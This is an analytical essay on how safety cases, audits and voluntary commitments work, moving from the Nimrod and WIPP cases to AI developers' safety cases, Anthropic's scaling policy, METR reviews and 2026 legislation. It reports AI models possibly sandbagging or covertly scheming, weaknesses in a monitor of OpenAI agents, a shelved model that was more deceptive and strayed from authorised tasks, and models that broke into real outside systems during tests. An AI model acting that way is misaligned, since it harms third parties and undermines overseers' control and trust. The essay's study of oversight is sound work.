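Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that authors would start from the dangers instead of assuming the aircraft was safe. The armed forces and their regulator would write them in-house, and the people who fly and maintain the aircraft would have a major role. Each type of aircraft would have one short case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. The case would have to give "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable. Under this British legal standard, an operator must reduce a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

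He also recommended an independent regulator for military aviation. The ministry created one, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), but kept the old name for the documents. The MAA's safety case manual, *MASSC*, now makes operators responsible for identifying and managing their own risks. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed risk cases as a method and rejected them.

Several of the criticisms had been made before. An inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, which began reporting in 2001, had heard that railway safety cases were bureaucratic, that outside consultants wrote them, and that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice. One witness said auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. This kind of audit is a conformity check, which the Nimrod safety case could have passed because the required document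 existed and had the required signatures.

### When a document carried weight

The science behind both accidents was already known. Fuel burns when it touches a hot enough pipe, and ordinary chemistry explains why packing organic material with that kind of waste is dangerous. *Known physics* therefore isn't enough to make a document reliable, but it's hard to see how the long-term case for WIPP could work without it. An analyst can extrapolate from a few years of laboratory measurements to 10,000 years only if the same laws will still apply.

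Reviewers can also test the parts separately, by measuring how fast steel corrodes in brine, how salt closes around a cavity and how much plutonium dissolves. *Frontier Questions and Emerging Directions in Nuclear Science and Technology* (2026) lists corrosion, chemical reactions and movement through rock among the processes that determine how a repository behaves, under heat and radiation that also change the site over time. Separate tests can still miss interactions between the parts. The Nimrod fire required both the duct and the refuelling system, each of which was tolerable alone.

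The two cases differ most clearly in how they were reviewed. The EPA is a separate agency that can close WIPP, and it changed the department's calculations before accepting them. QinetiQ was independent in name, but it had not clarified its role and did not read what it was approving. A reviewer needs the authority to refuse approval and enough time to find grounds for refusing. Haddon-Cave quotes the safety engineer Tim Kelly's warning that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but lack people who can challenge one.

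WIPP's regulator must also reopen the case on a schedule and whenever the department changes the design. The Nimrod case had no such requirement, and neither the ruptured duct nor the aircraft's heavier use led anyone to reconsider it. Reopening a case matters more for systems that change quickly, such as an aircraft that can acquire a new hazard from a modification made in an afternoon, than for salt that will be much the same in five years.

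These conditions come from two well-studied examples, not from a measured effect. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) points out that catastrophic failures are too rare to yield meaningful statistics on whether safety cases prevent them, and that industries write safety cases so differently that it's hard to identify which features help. WIPP's long-term case may yet prove wrong, but its critics have had specific numbers to attack and a regulator obliged to listen.

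### What AI safety cases have borrowed

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI developers write safety cases for their most capable models. Each safety case would set out an objective, an argument, the evidence and the scope within which the conclusion holds. They acknowledged critics who say that such documents give false assurance because they are so hard to write and review well. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers on domestic AI regulation are fairly optimistic about borrowing from nuclear power. These writers want developers to show that risks are below set limits, and they look to nuclear agencies, liability law and accident reporting as models.

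Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI researchers have borrowed enough from safety practice in other industries. AI researchers justify safety cases by their use in dangerous industries, but mostly write them about a finished model just before release. In aviation, a safety case covers design, manufacture, use and retirement. Engineers consider an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and tests are one part of the evidence. The record of safety cases in other industries is no reason to trust AI safety cases that leave out most of this.

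Feakins and colleagues draw their own example in a standard notation that breaks a main goal into smaller ones. The main goal is that the AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Haddon-Cave had warned about this notation in 2017, because a diagram that starts from the conclusion that a system is safe can become self-fulfilling. The example covers the system's whole life, but a reviewer would still need to look for what the diagram leaves out.

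The most detailed test so far is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind had argued in two steps that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims.

1. To cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances.
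2. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked sufficient ability in at least one of these.

Six reviewers spent about four person-months trying to show that the model was not safe to deploy. They found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said whether the case covered the model alone or also the tools and memory that users might connect to it. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

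The reviewers challenged the first step by citing two accidents in which ordinary software changes did enormous damage without any stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a bad release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost the firm over $460 million within 45 minutes in 2012. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both accidents were mistakes, and DeepMind could reply that deliberate sabotage is easier to spot. But the CrowdStrike update alone shows that normal oversight can let a severely harmful change through.

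On the second step, the reviewers used the logic of likelihood ratios to weigh the test results, but gave no numbers because the tests overlapped and any figures would have been subjective. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack these abilities in real use.

The review was severe, though the document may have been only a research exercise. The reviewers couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment, and they attributed its gaps to the state of the field. They also praised DeepMind for publishing it, because they couldn't have criticized it otherwise.

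### How many of the conditions hold for AI

Physics lets an analyst extrapolate from a salt sample, but AI has no equivalent. DeepMind tested its model on particular tasks, then made a claim about what the model could do elsewhere. Unlike salt, a model might also deliberately underperform when tested, which is known as *sandbagging*, and the reviewers noted that DeepMind had not ruled this out. They concluded from experience in other industries that behavioural tests alone can't justify a high-stakes deployment.

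Testing the parts separately is harder too. Feakins and colleagues object to writing separate safety cases for a model's initial training and its later stages, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They also expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on such complex systems.

DeepMind's argument also relied on human oversight, which the reviewers thought DeepMind had described too vaguely. An AI system can produce more work than people can check, and tired or hurried people miss warnings. WIPP's designers had to show that the site would be safe even if no one guarded it after the first century. An AI developer could similarly try to show how much harm would be possible if its monitoring failed, though for a capable model that harm might be large.

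A safety case is easier to make for a system with a narrow use. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) reports that the British nuclear industry doubts whether AI can readily meet its conservative standards. The paper still sketches a safety case for a hypothetical robot containing AI, arguing that a nuclear site is usually a well-constrained environment. A general-purpose model's environment is not constrained in this way, because millions of people can use the model for anything.

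Hostile review seems the easiest condition to meet, since six people working part-time found serious problems with little help from the company. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a checklist they can use to start such review earlier. It includes checking whether they have looked for evidence against their own claim, and suggests including at least one threat that nobody discusses in the literature. Time may be the main obstacle, because a single round of the outside review took three months, without any exchange of revisions, and developers are under commercial pressure to release models quickly.

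They will also have to reopen the case far more often than every five years. The reviewers pointed out that the model was safe because it lacked certain abilities, and that DeepMind was actively trying to improve some of them because they also make the model more useful. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Some companies now publish regular risk reports, and they could check whether the safety case still holds each time they write one.

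Nuclear regulators have also learned from accidents. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) notes that American rules changed after Three Mile Island and Fukushima, whereas people who fear an AI catastrophe often expect no second chance. It also presents the counterargument that most AI failures so far have been visible and gradual, so developers can improve their safeguards as they go. This argument depends on whether small failures have the same causes as large ones. WIPP's operators learned a great deal about packing drums from the 2014 release, but nothing about how the salt will behave in 5,000 years.

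## What commitments and audits can establish

A safety case is meant to persuade a reviewer on paper. In an *audit*, a reviewer examines what an organisation does, often to check whether it has kept a *commitment*, a public promise about its own conduct. Suppose an AI company has a rule that nobody may release a model until a safety team has tested it and two managers have signed the results. An auditor could ask five questions about this rule.

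| Question | Evidence needed | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the document exist? | A dated copy | Staff may ignore it |
| Does practice match it? | Test records and signatures for a sample of releases | The tests may be too easy |
| Is the practice adequate? | Trials with planted dangers, or outsiders trying to get past the safeguards | Managers may release the model whatever the tests find |
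| Did it change a decision? | A plan dated before the tests, and a different decision after them | The new decision may be no safer |
| Did events bear it out? | Incidents, and the number of occasions on which one could have happened | The next model may behave differently |

The questions get harder to answer from top to bottom, but stopping after the first or second can miss a failure. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters that should stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. According to one summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier. Its published policy promised such filters, so an auditor who only read the policy would have found nothing wrong.

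### When a promise predicts behaviour

Suppose a company would gain 100 by breaking a promise, and outsiders would find out 30% of the time. If the penalty is *P*, the company expects to lose 0.3 × *P*, so breaking the promise is profitable unless *P* is at least 100/0.3, or about 333. (If the company also has to give up the gain when it is caught, a penalty of about 233 is enough.) Doubling the chance of detection to 60% halves the necessary penalty from 333 to about 167. Better auditing can make up for weak penalties, up to a point.

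A company that breaks a voluntary promise mainly loses trust among customers, staff and governments. It can reduce that loss by openly changing the promise before it becomes burdensome to keep. Some promises predict behaviour even without a penalty, because they describe what the company would have done anyway. These promises are evidence of the company's present plans, but they give little reason to expect the same conduct once circumstances change. Readers should therefore ask what the company would have to give up to keep the promise when it matters most.

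### What sixteen companies promised the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models for dangers and labelling AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence on each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

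The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17% there, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure. A company got a point if the researchers found published documents showing that it had done what the indicator described, and no point if the documents were inadequate or missing. The scores therefore don't distinguish a company that did nothing from one that acted but published no evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish anything. They defend the method by arguing that the companies made their promises publicly and say they favour transparency.

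Silence is least informative about security, because a company may not want thieves to know how it guards its weights. Suppose that half of the companies have a programme to detect disloyal employees, and that 40% of those describe it publicly. If a company says nothing, the chance that it has a programme falls from 50% to 38%. A score of zero for silence is therefore some evidence of inaction, but not proof.

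The scores can also be too generous, since a company could describe a practice that its staff don't follow, and the researchers used no leaks, press reports or outside analyses. Even a perfect score would not show that the promise had any effect, because the company might have done the same without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they have done about it and what they changed as a result.

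Some low scores may not reflect broken promises. The first seven signatories limited their commitments to models more powerful than any then available, and some later signatories mostly don't develop models. The researchers therefore want future commitments to fit each company's role and to specify what evidence would show that they were kept.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause became a recommendation

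Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI, it was the first such safety framework, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate safeguards. Many people took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

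The promise always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. The table lists the changes that matter most to an outside checker.

| Version | Date | Change |
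|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A general argument that a model is far from dangerous replaces tests specified in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The security standard then next in line no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | The implied promise to pause disappears; a safety roadmap and regular risk reports are new |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request an outside review |
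| 3.4 | July 2026 | At least 200 employees, instead of all with regular clearance, see the unredacted risk reports |

The largest change in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was to separate what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to resist well-resourced states moved to the industry-wide list. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if one careful company paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

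GovAI reports another reason. Under the old policy, a company had a reason not to declare a model dangerous enough to cross a threshold, because it would then have had to adopt very costly safeguards or stop. Any promise that depends on the company's own measurements has this weakness, because honest measurement triggers the burden.

In GovAI's assessment, two researchers write that they disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argued that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on what its rivals do, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

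Their preference for honesty is reasonable, but the argument about rivals has no obvious limit. Almost any company can believe it is more careful than its competitors, and could use that belief to justify relaxing nearly any safeguard that slows it down. The argument would be easier to trust if the company had said in advance which evidence about its rivals would lead it to relax a safeguard, and who outside the company would check that evidence.

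Others object to what Anthropic is building, regardless of its policy. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a public statement about the company's risk-taking appeared in November 2026, the day before its shares went on sale, and now has more than 1,000 signatories. No audit of the policy could resolve this objection, because a company can follow its own rules perfectly while doing something that others think nobody should do.

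### Risk reports and who reviews them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. The company must explain how its models might cause a catastrophe, what safeguards are in place, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also report any failure to meet its roadmap goals. The chief executive and one other officer make the final decision, but the board and the Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already impose.

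Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument about misaligned models into eight claims, one of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. In one section, Claude, the company's own model, reviews the assessment. Claude may well catch mistakes in the reasoning, but its review is hardly independent evidence about whether Claude is safe.

Anthropic also promises two kinds of outside check. The first is a conformity check, in which a third party reviews about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. Anthropic says this review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The second, a full external review, goes further because the reviewers judge the reasoning and evidence in the risk report. But it is required only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research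 and omits so much from its public version that readers can't judge the conclusion. According to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust could have requested a full review of the August report but had not.

An external review of the first risk report found problems that a conformity check would have missed, because such a check would have recorded only that Anthropic had published the report. METR (2026) examined the claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not support it. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

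The threshold for automated research is disputed. Apart from the case of models that could replace the company's researchers altogether, it requires AI progress to run at about twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the increase and that progress will speed up further. "Twice" means two years of progress in one, so effective computing power that would otherwise grow ninefold a year would have to grow about 81-fold.

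In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further, saying that the "dramatic acceleration" part of the threshold seems to have been crossed (quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz, 2026).

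More data might not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold of twice the earlier rate of improvement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate from benchmark scores as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Estimates like these cannot establish whether the company is above or below 2, so the verdict depends on how the rule is worded and who applies it. Anthropic does both, and had revised the wording in April and again in July, explaining that the threshold was hard to define. It did let METR conduct a review without waiting for the threshold to make one compulsory, which counts in its favour.

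### What a sample of decisions can miss

An auditor who wants to know whether practice matches a document can rarely read everything. Suppose a company made 200 safety decisions last year and broke its own rules in 10 of them. The auditor draws 20 at random. The chance that she misses all 10 breaches is

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34.

A clean audit of 20 decisions would be unsurprising even if the company broke its rules 5% of the time. The auditor would have to read 51 decisions to bring the chance of missing every violation below 5%. If the only decision that broke the rules was the one that mattered, a sample of 20 would miss it nine times out of ten.

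The calculation assumes that she recognises every breach she reads and that the company did not choose the sample. If she recognises only half of the breaches, the chance of a clean result from 20 decisions rises to about 60%. An auditor with limited time should probably read all the most consequential decisions, such as releases of new models, and sample the rest.

Someone has to test a safeguard to find out whether it would stop a determined attacker or a misbehaving model, because records can't show this. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks on such a test inside OpenAI, as Bot Mutiny also reports. They found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this. A second test would be stronger evidence that the fixes work than the company's assurance.

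### Access, independence and pay

METR's access and its freedom to publish varied considerably during 2026. For its September evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of access to the model. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but requested no redactions.

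The study of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research went much deeper. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, saw internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic said it made the redactions mentioned earlier because the evidence could help other developers. That may be true, and a reader who trusts METR still learns something from its conclusion. But the public then relies on METR's judgement instead of the company's, which is better only to the extent that METR is competent and independent.

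In September, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, and said Anthropic would start at once. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team, from METR, and said evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Six METR employees now have desks and equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides what falls into each category.

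Anthropic compares the arrangement to examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its government examiners. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's policy excludes its employees' relatives, partners and housemates as reviewers, but not their friends.

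METR took no payment for the acceleration study, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and reports on its site that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. So it doesn't need the company's money, but it does need access, and it has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. A check like that could have tested OpenAI's old pledge, described earlier, to give a fifth of its computing power to alignment.

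Gyges is right about authority, but an evaluator without power can still be useful. METR disclosed the redactions, the cancelled check and that one of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so anyone can now ask the company about them. A good evaluation requires more than access. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators use such different methods that their results are hard to compare. Testing a model without the software around it can also give the wrong answer, because a weaker model with better software may do more than a stronger one.

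### Whether auditing becomes a ritual

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, is the classic warning about audits. It describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that because good teaching or good care is hard to measure, auditors examine an organisation's own system of controls, and its staff learn to produce the records that auditors want. The audit reassures people even though nobody has looked at the work itself. When something goes wrong, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

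An annual review that covers only procedures is open to this criticism. It might confirm that Anthropic published its reports on time and briefed the right people, even if its filters had a gap that year.

The reliability of an audit depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted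 less.

The experiment shows that an audit can change what happens in the world, but it worked partly because a second inspector could measure the same chimney. Few claims about AI safety can be checked that way. Nobody can directly measure how likely a model is to deceive its users, for example. But an inspector could check whether a filter is switched on, or whether a supposedly isolated computer can reach the internet, and those checks are well worth repeating without notice.

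### What the law asks companies to document

GovAI notes that company frameworks such as Anthropic's also became a basis for regulation. Three sets of rules now call for similar documents from the largest developers.

| Rules | What a developer has to document | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, regular summaries of the risk from models it uses internally, and serious incidents | State officials receive the summaries and incident reports; no compulsory outside audit |
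| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | A safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | A new office within the state's financial regulator |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | A safety framework, and a report on each model before release | The European Commission, with independent evaluators in some cases |

SB 53 requires a large developer not only to have a framework but to follow it, so the state can penalise a gap between the document and practice. But the developer writes the framework and nobody has to approve it as adequate, so a company that fears penalties has a reason to promise less. Anthropic states in its scaling policy that it deals with statutory requirements in a separate document, and its more ambitious promises remain voluntary.

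The EU code comes closest to requiring an independent judgement of adequacy. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is no more dangerous than one already assessed or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal while there are so few evaluators.

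SB 53's penalties are much smaller than the AI Act's. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If the chance of detection is 30%, a fine of that size deters only violations worth less than $300,000 to the company, a tiny amount compared with the revenue from a leading model. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which is almost $2 billion for a company taking in $65 billion a year, as Anthropic was in September. At the same chance of detection, that fine would deter violations worth up to about $585 million.

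### Decisions and incidents in 2026

A cancelled release is some of the best public evidence that safety tests affect decisions. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

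Giving up a planned release is expensive, and a company whose tests were only for show would rarely do it, so the decision is more convincing than any statement that OpenAI takes safety seriously. But it shows only that one model failed the standard, not that the standard is high enough. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. If OpenAI published both models' results on the same tests, along with the pass mark it had set before testing either, outsiders could see whether the new model had improved or the standard had changed.

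Anthropic's decisions are harder to trace to its policy. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, when it also announced the training delay described earlier. The pause came nine months after Anthropic dropped the policy language that had implied it would pause. Version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, commits the company to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead over every rival, although Anthropic says there that it would strongly consider pausing in others.

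The policy may still have contributed. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy by mid-November. To show that a document changed a decision, a company would need a dated record, made before anyone applied the document, of what it planned to do. Without one, it is unclear whether the policy caused the pause or Anthropic's leaders would have paused anyway.

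Security incidents that year also tested claims about containment. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests.

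Anthropic disclosed its four incidents between 30 July and 9 September, and published its August risk report in the same period. The report lists isolating models during training and testing as one of the measures that block harm. The incidents show that this measure failed in at least some tests. The report's broader claim that the risk of a catastrophe was low depends partly on the company's barriers being set up as described, and on its models staying within their tasks when a barrier fails. The incidents are evidence against both, but they don't contradict the broader claim, because none of them came close to a catastrophe.

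In that report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". A change in the right direction is better than none, but nobody can score a rating given only in words. Readers could compare a dated probability with other forecasters' estimates and with next year's rating.

Accounts of all these incidents came mainly from the companies whose barriers had failed. In July, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such cases, including the questions they should answer and the access they might need. Investigators should also ask for the number of similar tests in which the barrier held, since four failures in a hundred tests would suggest a faulty procedure, while four in a million might be isolated mistakes.
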